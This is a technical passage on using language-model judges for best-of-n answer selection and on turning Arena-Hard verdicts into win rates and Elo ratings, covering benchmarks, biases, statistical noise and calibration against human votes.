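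Judges are also biased towards particular numbers. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept a five-point scale for rating summaries and changed only the labels. The rank correlation between Llama-3.1-8B and human ratings was 0.31 with labels 1 to 5, 0.26 with 2 to 6, and 0.43 with 3 to 7. With labels 2 to 6, the model gave a score of 4 most of the time. Changing a judge's scale can therefore change how well its scores match human ratings, so the judge needs to be tested again.

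### JETTS: ten judges choosing among ten answers

A judge's accuracy on pairs is only indirect evidence of how well it selects answers. Zhou and colleagues at Salesforce built the benchmark JETTS to test selection more directly. They ran ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on answers from up to eight generators with 6.7 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts come from three datasets on mathematics, three on programming and two on instruction following. For each prompt, the generator wrote one greedy answer and sampled nine more at temperature 1, and the judge chose among all ten.

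Scores on these datasets have very different ranges, so Zhou and colleagues report normalised helpfulness:

$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

The three p values are the average performance of the judge's picks, the greedy answers, and the answers that an oracle with perfect knowledge would pick from the ten. An h of 1 means perfect selection. Always returning the greedy answer gives an h of 0 without any judging, so a judge with a negative h has made the output worse despite using much more computation.

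For example, Llama-3.1-8B solved 85.7% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with greedy decoding. An oracle would have reached 96.4%, and random selection 82.1%. Selection with SFR-Judge 70B reached 93.7%, which gives h = 0.75. Selection with Prometheus-2-7B reached 85.2%, which gives h = −0.04.

Averages over all datasets and generators were much lower. The table gives each judge's result under the rule that suited it best.

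| Selector | Average h |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 |
| Random selection | −0.193 |

Even the best judge obtained less than a fifth of the available gain over greedy decoding. Sampling at temperature 1 explains part of the shortfall, because it puts random selection at −0.193. Relative to random selection, Prometheus-2-7B obtained roughly 7% of the possible gain and Skywork-Critic 70B roughly 31%.

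The two Skywork judges differ by only about 4 percentage points on RewardBench, but in JETTS the large one had more than four times the helpfulness of the small one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because its pairs come from different models, so a judge can often rely on style or formatting. All ten JETTS candidates come from one generator and look much alike.

Pairwise comparison usually beat single ratings. With single ratings, judges gave top marks to a large share of the ten answers, and the most lenient regularly gave all ten the same score. Zhou and colleagues calculated that results could range from very poor to nearly perfect, depending on how these ties were broken. Themis, the only judge in the set that couldn't compare pairs, finished last.

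Some of the pairwise advantage may come from fewer ties, since JETTS used the written scores and did not average over token probabilities. Even with averaging, GPT-4o in Wang and colleagues' tests was more accurate on RewardBench when it compared pairs (90.5%) than when it scored answers singly (88.0%). But on human-labelled pairs from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, Prometheus-2-7B reached 81.6% with averaged single scores and at most 75.4% when asked to name the better answer. With a small judge, n scoring calls with averaging might therefore do as well as n(n−1) pairwise calls. These figures only measure accuracy on pairs, so this would need to be tested on real selection.

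Nearly every judge helped most with instruction following, usually helped less with mathematics, and mostly made code worse. In mathematics, judges of about 8 billion parameters made the output of 70-billion-parameter generators worse on average. Larger judges did better in mathematics, but size made no difference on code.

The improvement in instruction following appears on only one of the two datasets. Every selection rule helped on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo decides which answers are better, but none helped on IFEval, where a program checks whether each answer obeys the instructions. Perhaps the judges can identify good writing but can't reliably check exact requirements. They may also favour the same kinds of answers as GPT-4 Turbo, and these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

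In mathematics, none of the judges reliably beat a majority vote over the ten final answers, which needs no judge. More recent evidence favours judges. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) compared the two methods on 16,278 questions from five benchmarks, and the judge's first choice beat the vote on every one, by 4.3 to 10.6 percentage points. The advantage was largest when there were few candidates, and when fewer than a quarter of them were correct. The second result makes sense because a vote is likely to fail when correct answers are rare, whereas a good judge can succeed if even one candidate is correct.

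JETTS also tested judges in two other roles. In one, the judge chose which unfinished answers the generator should continue, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained to assess individual steps in math solutions beat all ten judges. In the other, the generator revised its answer using the judge's written criticism. No judge's criticism improved the answers enough to beat both greedy decoding and ordinary selection, partly because the judges often focused on style and missed real errors.

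### What averaging over references adds

The main evidence for minimum Bayes risk decoding with language-model judges comes from a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues did not test the method. With Prometheus-2-7B as the judge, minimum Bayes risk decoding scored 3.6 points higher than greedy decoding on AlpacaEval 2.0, while best-of-30 scored 1.7 points higher.

The paper also compares the two rules on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scored the selected answers from 1 to 10. Its text mentions five judges, but its results list six, and minimum Bayes risk decoding scored higher with all six.

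| Selecting judge | Gain over greedy, best-of-n | Gain over greedy, minimum Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| JudgeLM-7B | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| JudgeLM-33B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.06 | 0.41 |

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. Judges may score more accurately when they have a reference, even if it is only another candidate. Averaging may also reduce the effect of any single mistake. One mistaken 5 can decide the result in best-of-n, but it is only one of 30 scores in minimum Bayes risk decoding. If the judge's errors were independent, averaging 30 scores would shrink them by a factor of about 5.5. Real errors are only partly independent, since a judge that overrates long answers will overrate a long candidate against every reference, and averaging doesn't remove that bias.

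Ties could also explain part of the gain. Prometheus gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5, so best-of-30 must often choose at random among the top candidates, whereas averages of 30 such scores can differ by as little as a thirtieth of a point. Consistent with this, Starling-RM-7B, a reward model with continuous scores, gained 0.34 on MT-Bench with plain best-of-n, slightly more than Prometheus gained with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which takes 30 times as many calls. But Starling is also much better than Prometheus at judging chat on RewardBench, which alone might explain the result. A fairer comparison would give best-of-n 30 sampled scores per candidate, so that both rules use the same number of calls. Wu and colleagues left the question to future work.

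Some of the gain needs no judge. When Wu and colleagues replaced Prometheus with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, minimum Bayes risk decoding still gained 1.3 points on AlpacaEval, close to the 1.7 of best-of-n with a judge. Picking a typical answer therefore seems to help in itself. Sampling a single answer, with no selection, also helped. Nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.5 gained 1.5 points over greedy decoding, averaged over two of the generators, while best-of-n gained 2.1 and minimum Bayes risk decoding 3.4 on the same two. Other sampling settings gained as little as 0.4. Best-of-n thus seems to have only a small advantage over a well-chosen sampling method, and minimum Bayes risk decoding a larger one.

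A human evaluation gave results in the same direction but was too small to be conclusive. Four volunteers compared 60 pairs of answers from Llama-2-70B. They preferred the minimum Bayes risk answer 18 times and the greedy one 10 times, and rated the rest equal. When the comparison was between best-of-n and greedy answers, they preferred best-of-n 13 times and greedy 11 times. The human evidence is stronger in machine translation. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) reports that human raters have consistently preferred selection by quality metrics, including minimum Bayes risk decoding, to greedy output.

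### Several languages at once

Selection rules that work in English may not carry over to other languages. In *When Life Gives You Samples*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) studied models with 8 and 111 billion parameters on open-ended requests, mathematics and translation in seven languages. They concluded that both sampling and selection need adjusting to the language and the task.

*Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (2025) shows that a better set of candidates doesn't always lead to a better choice. The researchers asked each model the same questions in several languages, which made it more likely that at least one candidate was right. Each model then judged its own answers in pairs, in both orders. For all but one model, the answers it chose were less accurate than when it chose from English candidates alone. In most settings, a simple majority vote did better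 than the judge.

### Judging all the candidates together, or merging them

Longer context windows let the judge see every candidate in one prompt, which takes less compute than a round robin. Wu and colleagues tried this with two Llama 3.1 models, which read all 30 of their own answers and picked the most consistent one. This method gained 2.4 points over greedy decoding on AlpacaEval, about half the 4.9 points gained by minimum Bayes risk decoding with Prometheus, but it used one long call instead of 900 short ones. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trains small reasoning models specifically for this kind of choice.

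Picking the best answer from a set is harder than comparing two answers. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges on the work of research agents, found them less accurate at picking a verified answer from among four to seven flawed alternatives than at telling it from one. Part of the drop occurs because the best answer has to win more comparisons. With six answers it has to win five, so a judge that is right on 90% of pairs would pick it only 59% of the time if the judge's errors were independent.

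All these rules return one of the candidates unchanged. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) argue that this discards useful material in the losing answers, and they have a language model merge the candidates into a new one. For the pancake question, the new answer could combine the lemon juice method with the yoghurt alternative. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar idea to minimum Bayes risk decoding for answers with a clear structure. If the answer is a number and the loss is the squared error, the best choice is the average of the candidates, which may not equal any of them. In the paper's experiments, answers constructed this way beat the best existing candidate.

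*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* cites earlier work in which merged answers were often copies of one input, and gives this as a reason to select an answer rather than merge several. Selection is also easier to train, because the experimenter can check every candidate for correctness in advance, while each merged answer needs a new check.

Merging answers would also spoil the procedure as a test of judges, because the model doing the merging can improve the answers through its own writing or knowledge. A gain would then no longer show that it recognised quality in what the generator wrote. Under a selection rule, such as those available for the test Pombal and colleagues proposed, the judge can only return text the generator has produced.

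## Turning verdicts against a reference into a win rate

Whichever rule picks the answers, the experimenter still has to check whether they are better than the baseline outputs. Wu and colleagues used AlpacaEval for this. Arena-Hard is another such benchmark and has multilingual versions.

### From 500 prompts to 1,000 verdicts

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In Arena-Hard, a language model judges the answers instead, and every model is compared with the same opponent. LMSYS, the group behind the Arena, describes in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) how it built the first version of Arena-Hard, v0.1, from 200,000 questions that Arena users had asked. Software sorted the questions into more than 4,000 topics, and language models checked them against seven criteria, such as whether an answer needs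 specialist knowledge. LMSYS kept 250 topics whose questions met at least six criteria on average, and drew two questions at random from each.

GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, wrote the 500 reference answers. The evaluating judge, GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then reads the reference and the answer under test and gives one of five verdicts: A is much better, A is better, they are about equal, B is better, or B is much better. It judges each pair again with the order swapped, so every system gets 1,000 verdicts.

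The final score is a win rate against the reference. On the first leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4%, Llama-3-8B 20.6% and Gemma-2B 3.0%. The reference, GPT-4-0314, had 50% by definition. To test best-of-n selection, an experimenter enters the 500 selected answers as one system and the 500 greedy answers as another.

### How much a strong verdict counts

The score weights verdicts by strength rather than taking the plain share won. LMSYS wanted big losses to lower the score more than small ones, and the benchmark's published code counts a strong verdict as three ordinary ones. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

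Suppose a system gets 400 strong wins, 250 ordinary wins, 200 ties, 100 ordinary losses and 50 strong losses. If all verdicts have equal weight and a tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 75%. If strong verdicts have triple weight, the win rate is 1,550 out of 1,900, or 82%. If the five verdicts are instead scored 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, the average score is 0.71.

Real scores vary just as much with the scale. GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.6% on LMSYS's leaderboard but 0.685 in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a data page that uses an evenly spaced scale. The "Arena-Hard win rates" in two papers may therefore differ by more than most selection methods gain.

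Triple weighting also affects pairs on which the judge's verdict flips when the order changes. An ordinary win in one order and an ordinary loss in the other add up to a tie, as they should, but a strong win in one order and an ordinary loss in the other count as three wins to one loss.

### What later versions changed

Version 2.0 adds a correction for style and has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, and each of these two sets has its own reference. Researchers at Cohere translated the original prompts to make m-Arena-Hard v0.1, and Khairi and colleagues translated hard prompts from version 2.0 to make m-Arena-Hard v2.0. The table follows *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), a software package that runs all four versions. The reference answers for m-Arena-Hard v2.0 are the package's own.

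| Version | Prompts | Reference answers | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |
| m-Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 in each of 23 languages | Aya Expanse 8B | GPT-4o |
| m-Arena-Hard v2.0 | 498 in each of 23 languages | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |

Scores from different versions, or from the two halves of v2.0, aren't comparable. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 75.7% in creative writing and 51.1% on hard prompts, but the difference depends as much on the two references as on the model.

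The multilingual versions have no settled procedure. *mR3* (2025), a paper on multilingual judges, used GPT-4.1-mini as the evaluating judge for m-Arena-Hard v2.0, and *Tower+* (2025), a paper on translation models, ran the earlier version in only five languages. Readers need to know the prompts, languages, reference and judge to interpret an m-Arena-Hard result.

### From a win share to a rating

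The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a strength θ and assumes that the difference between two strengths determines how often one system beats the other:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

A program looks for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. On Chatbot Arena, where hundreds of models meet in changing pairs, this does real work, because it combines many indirect comparisons. On Arena-Hard every system meets only the reference. If system i has $W_i$ wins and $L_i$ losses after weighting, its strength appears in only one part of the log-likelihood:

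$$W_i \log P(i \text{ beats ref}) + L_i \log\left(1 - P(i \text{ beats ref})\right)$$

This is highest when the predicted win rate equals $W_i/(W_i+L_i)$, the win share in the input data, so the fit adds no information here. LMSYS reports that its fitted scores are statistically more stable than plain win rates, but the Bradley–Terry model can't be the reason when there is only one opponent.

Elo ratings express the same strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one. To convert, multiply θ by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and add any constant. For two systems whose ratings differ by D,

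$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}, \qquad D = 400 \log_{10}\frac{P}{1-P}$$

| Win rate | Odds | Rating difference D |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 70 |
| 66.4% | 1.98 | 118 |
| 80% | 4.00 | 241 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 382 |

Only differences between ratings on the same leaderboard are meaningful. The Arena sets the absolute level by fixing one model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114 points, as LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains. Two models rated 1,200 on different leaderboards therefore aren't necessarily equally good.

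### The implied win rate

To compare the selected answers with the baseline, the experimenter subtracts one rating from the other and converts the difference back into a win rate. The reference's rating drops out. It's the same as dividing odds. Write $p_s$ for the selected answers' win rate against the reference and $p_b$ for the baseline's:

$$R = \frac{p_s/(1-p_s)}{p_b/(1-p_b)}, \qquad P_{\text{implied}} = \frac{R}{1+R}$$

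If the baseline wins 20% of the time against the reference and the selected answers win 30%, their odds are 0.25 and 0.43. The ratio of these odds is 1.71, which gives the selected answers an implied win rate of 63% over the baseline.

| Baseline against reference | Selected against reference | Rating difference | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 70 | 60% |
| 20% | 30% | 94 | 63% |
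| 5% | 10% | 130 | 68% |
| 1% | 2% | 122 | 67% |

The last row is the most worrying, because one more win per hundred prompts there gives a larger implied win rate than ten more wins per hundred at the top of the table. When win rates are small, the odds nearly equal the win rate, so doubling the wins roughly doubles the odds, however small the starting rate.

This makes some sense, since a weak chess player who doubles his score against a grandmaster from 1% to 2% has probably improved a lot. But the chess player faces the same opponent in the same game each time, while prompts differ. Suppose the baseline beats the reference on 5% of prompts, and selection changes the output on only another 5%, where the baseline loses to the reference and the selected answer beats the reference. The win rate against the reference rises from 5% to 10%, which gives an implied win rate of 68% over the baseline.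 In a head-to-head comparison with the baseline, counting ties as half, the selected answers would get 52.5%.

The implied win rate can also be too low. Suppose selection makes every answer slightly better but raises the share that beat a strong reference only from 5% to 6%. Those figures imply that selected answers win 55% of the time against unselected ones, but a judge able to detect the small improvements would prefer the selected answer every time in a direct comparison.

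Very low win rates are common among small models. Lushtaku and colleagues ran eight open models on m-Arena-Hard v2.0, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reference. In Polish, six of them won 3% or less. Tiny Aya Global won about 3% and Apertus-8B about 2%, which implies a 60% win rate for Tiny Aya Global over Apertus-8B, although their results differ by only roughly five prompts out of 498.

### What the verdicts can and can't establish

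Take the rise from 20% to 30% on 500 prompts, and suppose for simplicity that each prompt produces one win or loss for each system. The verdicts might break down like this:

| | Baseline beats reference | Baseline loses to reference |
|---|---|---|
| Selected answer beats reference | 75 | 75 |
| Selected answer loses to reference | 25 | 325 |

If the judge's preferences are consistent, the selected answer must be better than the baseline on the 75 prompts where it beats the reference and the baseline loses, and worse on the 25 where the reverse happens. The other 400 prompts don't show which answer is better, since when two answers both lose to the reference, either could be the better one. In a direct comparison without ties, the selected answers could therefore win on anywhere from 15% to 95% of prompts. Narrowing this range to 63% requires the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model as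 well as the data.

An equally reasonable assumption gives a different win rate. Suppose some prompts are harder than others, and selection multiplies the odds of beating the reference by the same factor on every prompt. The best estimate of that factor uses only the prompts where the two systems have different results. It is 75/25, or 3, which implies a win rate of 75%. Pooling all prompts before computing the odds understates the effect, because it mixes prompts where almost any answer beats the reference with prompts where almost none does.

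### How noisy the figure is

The usual approximation for the sampling variance of log odds is 1/(np(1−p)). For 20% and 30% on 500 prompts, this gives 0.0125 and 0.0095. If the two results are independent, the variances add up, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.0125 + 0.0095} = 0.148$$

The logarithm of 1.71 is 0.539. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side runs from 0.248 to 0.830, which converts to an implied win rate between 56% and 70%. The experiment shows an improvement, but the interval is too wide to determine whether it is modest or large. With this much data, two judges with win rates of 60% and 65% would usually be indistinguishable.

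The noise is worse at lower win rates. A rise from 5% to 10% has an interval of about 56% to 78%. For a rise from 1% to 2% (five wins becoming ten), the approximation is crude but gives about 41% to 86%. The experimenter couldn't then rule out that selection had made the outputs worse.

The two results aren't independent, though, since both systems answer the same prompts. If the reference answer to one prompt is poor, both are likely to beat it. Write r for the correlation between their results across prompts. The variance of the difference becomes

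$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{p_s(1-p_s)} + \frac{1}{p_b(1-p_b)} - \frac{2r}{\sqrt{p_s(1-p_s)\,p_b(1-p_b)}}\right)$$

In the breakdown above, r is 0.49, and the interval narrows to about 58% to 68%. This gain in precision takes no extra judging, but it requires the verdicts for each prompt, which papers often don't publish. A reader who has only the two win rates has to use the wider interval.

Leaderboard intervals don't solve this, because each one describes a single system against the reference. LMSYS computes its intervals by bootstrapping, which means it resamples the verdicts at random with replacement, refits the scores, and repeats this 100 times. To get an interval for the implied win rate, the experimenter should resample whole prompts and recompute both systems' scores each time. Resampling the 1,000 verdicts separately would treat the two orders of the same pair as independent evidence.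 In the worst case, where the second order always repeats the first verdict, the interval would be about 30% too narrow.

The judge's own randomness matters much less. LMSYS ran the whole evaluation of GPT-3.5 Turbo three times at temperature 0 and got 23.05%, 22.93% and 22.75%.

### Preferences that go in circles

Subtracting ratings assumes that preferences are transitive, so that if one system beats the reference more often than another does, it also beats that other system in a direct comparison, and by the predicted amount. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using AlpacaEval with 20 models and two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

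With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, cycles among three models' answers occurred on 4.0% of prompts when the models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, cycles occurred on 21% to 23% of prompts, regardless of the gap in quality.

No cycles remained among the 20 models when results were averaged over all prompts, but the sizes of the preferences were still inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50% when compared directly. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%. With Claude 3 Opus as the reference, the implied win rate of GPT-4 Turbo over GPT-4o would have been 54.8%. The apparent improvement of nearly five points would have come from comparing the two models indirectly.

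That makes the effect of selection harder to measure, because a selected answer and a baseline output come from the same generator and are often close in quality. Xu and colleagues found the most inconsistency with the stronger judge in such close comparisons. The gains from selection are also often only a few points.

Position bias is part of the problem. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the order of the answers affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of prompts. Order affected GPT-4 Turbo far less, and averaging its verdicts over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than assigning the order at random. But some cycles remained even where order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs. It might prefer one pancake answer to another for being more precise, then prefer a third to the first for being friendlier.

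Asking the judge to reason before its verdict reduced position bias but led to more cycles, and allowing ties made both problems worse. Xu and colleagues got a ranking that agreed better with human votes by replacing the single reference with a round robin among all 20 models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. With a correction for length, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

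### Choosing the reference

The choice of reference changes rankings as well as scores. When Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the reference in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, asked which references work best. They collected over 850,000 verdicts from five judges on Arena-Hard v2.0, so that each of 22 models could serve as the reference for the others. They compared the ranking each reference produced with the ranking from all pairwise comparisons. Their measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, gave a τ of 0.957. The strongest model, o3, gave the lowest, 0.818, and the weakest models also made poor references.

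One-sided comparisons with a reference do little to rank the other models. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't separate the models that lost. With o3 as the reference, an average pair of models received different verdicts on only 45% of prompts. With o3-mini, the best reference by this measure, the figure was 61%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also worked out how many prompts it takes to show that one system is better than another. Their test uses only the prompts on which the two systems get different verdicts against the reference. It has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist.

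| Better system's share of differing verdicts | Differing verdicts needed | Prompts needed, o3-mini as reference | Prompts needed, o3 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

The 500 prompts in v0.1 and the 750 in v2.0 are thus too few to detect a small advantage. Accounting for the strength of each verdict helps somewhat. In a simulation with an average reference, it reduced the number of prompts needed to detect the smallest advantage from 1,143 to 930.

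A frontier model is therefore a bad reference for a 7-billion-parameter generator. Suppose the true implied win rate is 63%, and we estimate it from 500 prompts, treating the two results as independent. If the baseline beats the reference half the time, the interval is 57% to 69%. If the baseline beats the reference only 5% of the time, the interval widens to 51% to 74%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding an outside reference when the experiment has a natural baseline. In best-of-n selection, that baseline is the greedy answer. The experimenter can have the evaluating judge compare the selected answer with the greedy answer, in both orders, and report a head-to-head win rate. This requires no odds ratio or transitivity assumption. It also takes slightly fewer comparisons. Testing five selecting judges takes five sets of comparisons, while using an outside reference takes six, because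 the baseline must also be compared with the reference.

An outside reference is useful when an experiment covers several generators, because it puts all their outputs on one scale. Published benchmarks also come with reference answers and known scores for other models. But neither advantage matters much for testing whether selection improved one generator's output.

### How large the improvement is

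As with the near-identical pancake answers, a win rate of 63% doesn't measure how much better the selected answers are. Arena-Hard's triple weight partly reflects the size of the difference, but combines it with how often the answers win. Suppose the baseline gets 200 ordinary wins, 400 ordinary losses and 400 strong losses, which gives a weighted win rate of 11.1%. Selection then turns 200 of the strong losses into ordinary ones. The selected answers win no more often than the baseline's, yet their weighted win rate is 14.3% and the implied win rate is 57%. The answers probably did get better, but a reader would take 57% to mean that they won more often. Publishing the counts of all five verdicts would show whether the answers won more often or lost less badly.

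### Length, style and order

Longer answers tend to win. LMSYS tested this by telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain things in as much detail as possible, which raised the average answer from 328 tokens to 421. Its win rate against the reference rose from 23.2% to 29.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and from 28.0% to 40.8% with Claude 3 Opus. These increases imply win rates of 58% and 64% over the ordinary answers, so one sentence in the prompt did as much as a respectable best-of-n result. An instruction to be chatty also made the answers longer but barely changed the score, so the judges weren't rewarding length alone. Some of the added detail may have been useful.

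A selecting judge with a taste for long answers could produce the same kind of gain. The usual correction adds a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{1 - P(A \text{ beats } B)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

Here $\ell$ is the standardised length of an answer, and γ, fitted from the verdicts, measures how much length helps. The corrected win rate leaves out the last term, so it estimates the win rate if both answers were equally long. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a version that also accounts for the difficulty of each prompt. The style control in Arena-Hard v2.0 adjusts for formatting, such as headings and lists, as well as length.

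In Xu and colleagues' data, the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 81.4% to 95.0%. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because they used a version of the Arena ranking that was itself corrected for style.

No such correction separates padding from substance. If a judge picks the lemon juice answer because it explains why the acid matters, the extra length is useful, and the correction removes part of a real gain. The correction also covers only the features in the formula, so it would not remove the effect of a confident tone or a flattering opening. It is safest to report the win rate with and without the correction, along with the average length of the selected and baseline answers. If the gain disappears after correction, the experimenter should read some of the answers.

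Swapping the order of the answers keeps position bias from favouring either side, but the bias still pulls every win rate towards 50%. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first on 20% of prompts, those prompts split evenly. True win rates of 5% and 10% against the reference would then appear as 14% and 18%, and the second system's implied win rate over the first would fall from 68% to 57%. In practice the distortion would probably be smaller for weak systems, because order sways judges less when one answer is clearly better.

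Finally, the score depends on the judge. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the score of Yi-34B, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made, doubled from 23.1% to 46.6%. Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 46.8% to 63.6%, perhaps partly because judges favour related models. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) gives a more recent example from the Arena-Hard leaderboard, where Gemini 2.5 scored 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another. The published margins of error were about 2 points because they cover only the sampling of verdicts.

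### Would people agree with the ratings?

A judge's ratings can be precise and still differ from the ratings people would give. Two projects from 2026 measured the difference by having language models judge pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena users had already voted on.

In JudgeArena, Lushtaku and colleagues replace the five verdicts with two scores from 0 to 10, one for each answer. They turn the difference into a probability:

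$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Scores of 8 and 2 become a win probability of 86%, and scores of 9 and 8 become 57%. Both would count as full wins under an ordinary win-or-loss verdict. The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these probabilities.

On 2,000 comparisons among 20 strong models, the resulting Elo ratings differed from the human ones by 54 points on average. An error of that size would turn a 50% win rate between two evenly matched systems into 58%. On single comparisons, the best judges reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.17 with the human voters, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. People also disagree a lot about close pairs; when the researchers relabelled 200 prompts themselves, they reached only about 0.2. For three languages, the judges' agreement with people was indistinguishable from chance, which should concern anyone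 who runs m-Arena-Hard in a language where nobody has checked the judge.

Kargi and Salinas tested 55 models with eight judges and about 25,000 comparisons per judge. They first fitted ratings to plain wins, ties and losses. These ratings put the models mostly in the right order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but strong models were rated too high and weak ones too low. The average error was 45.9 Elo points.

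This happens because a judge can be consistent about small differences that divide people. Suppose a judge scores A one point above B on every prompt. Plain verdicts would give A a 100% win rate and an infinite lead. But Kargi and Salinas found that the judge's choice matched the human one only 53% of the time when the scores were very close, compared with 85% when they were more than 4 points apart. They therefore used the same kind of formula as JudgeArena, but fitted the factor in the exponent to human votes, which gave values between 0.36 and 0.60, depending on the judge. The average error fell to 17.9 points, and the order of the models hardly changed.

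An implied win rate computed from plain verdicts is therefore probably too far from 50%, at least as a prediction of human preferences, so the direction of a gain is more trustworthy than its size. Experimenters who need the size could collect scores instead of verdicts and calibrate them in the same way.

Kargi and Salinas also provide an interval that accounts for both sampling noise and the judge's disagreement with people. They use split conformal prediction, starting with models that have both a human rating and a judge-based rating. For each model, they divide the gap between the two ratings by the standard error of the judge-based rating. They then find the value that about 90% of these ratios fall below. A new model's interval is its judge-based rating plus or minus that value times its standard error. In tests with 27 models for calibration and 28 held out, the intervals contained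 the human rating about as often as intended, or slightly more often.

With plain verdicts, the typical interval was 132 to 261 Elo points wide, depending on the judge. Calibrated probabilities made it 39% to 70% narrower, but even the narrowest, at 74 points, extends 37 points to either side. A lead of 37 points corresponds to a win rate of 55%, so many best-of-n gains would be too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the judge's error should cancel when both systems use the same generator, so these widths are too pessimistic for comparing selected and baseline answers.

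In another respect it may be too optimistic, because the guarantee holds only if the new system resembles the ones used for calibration, which were ordinary models. Best-of-n output consists of answers that a judge has already picked for their high scores, and nobody has shown that the evaluating judge's errors on such answers are the usual size.

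## An experiment that ranks judges by the gains they produce

Pombal and colleagues used best-of-n selection to compare their M-Prometheus judges with seven others. Each judge chose among answers from the same generator, and the judges were ranked by how much their choices improved on the generator's greedy answers. This ranking looks very different from a ranking by benchmark accuracy.

### The judges

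M-Prometheus is a set of three judges with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, made by fine-tuning the general-purpose Qwen2.5-Instruct models. The training data includes the English data from Prometheus 2, which GPT-4 generated. Pombal and colleagues added 10,000 scored answers and 10,000 pairs in each of French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote instructions in each language and then five answers per instruction, one for each score from 1 to 5, with feedback in English. Another 80,000 examples are scored translations from English into eight languages.

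The other judges are the three untuned Qwen2.5 models, two sizes of Prometheus 2, Glider 3B and Hercule 7B. Glider's fine-tuning data is all in English. Hercule's is the English Prometheus data translated into six languages, including French and Hindi but not Chinese.

### The test

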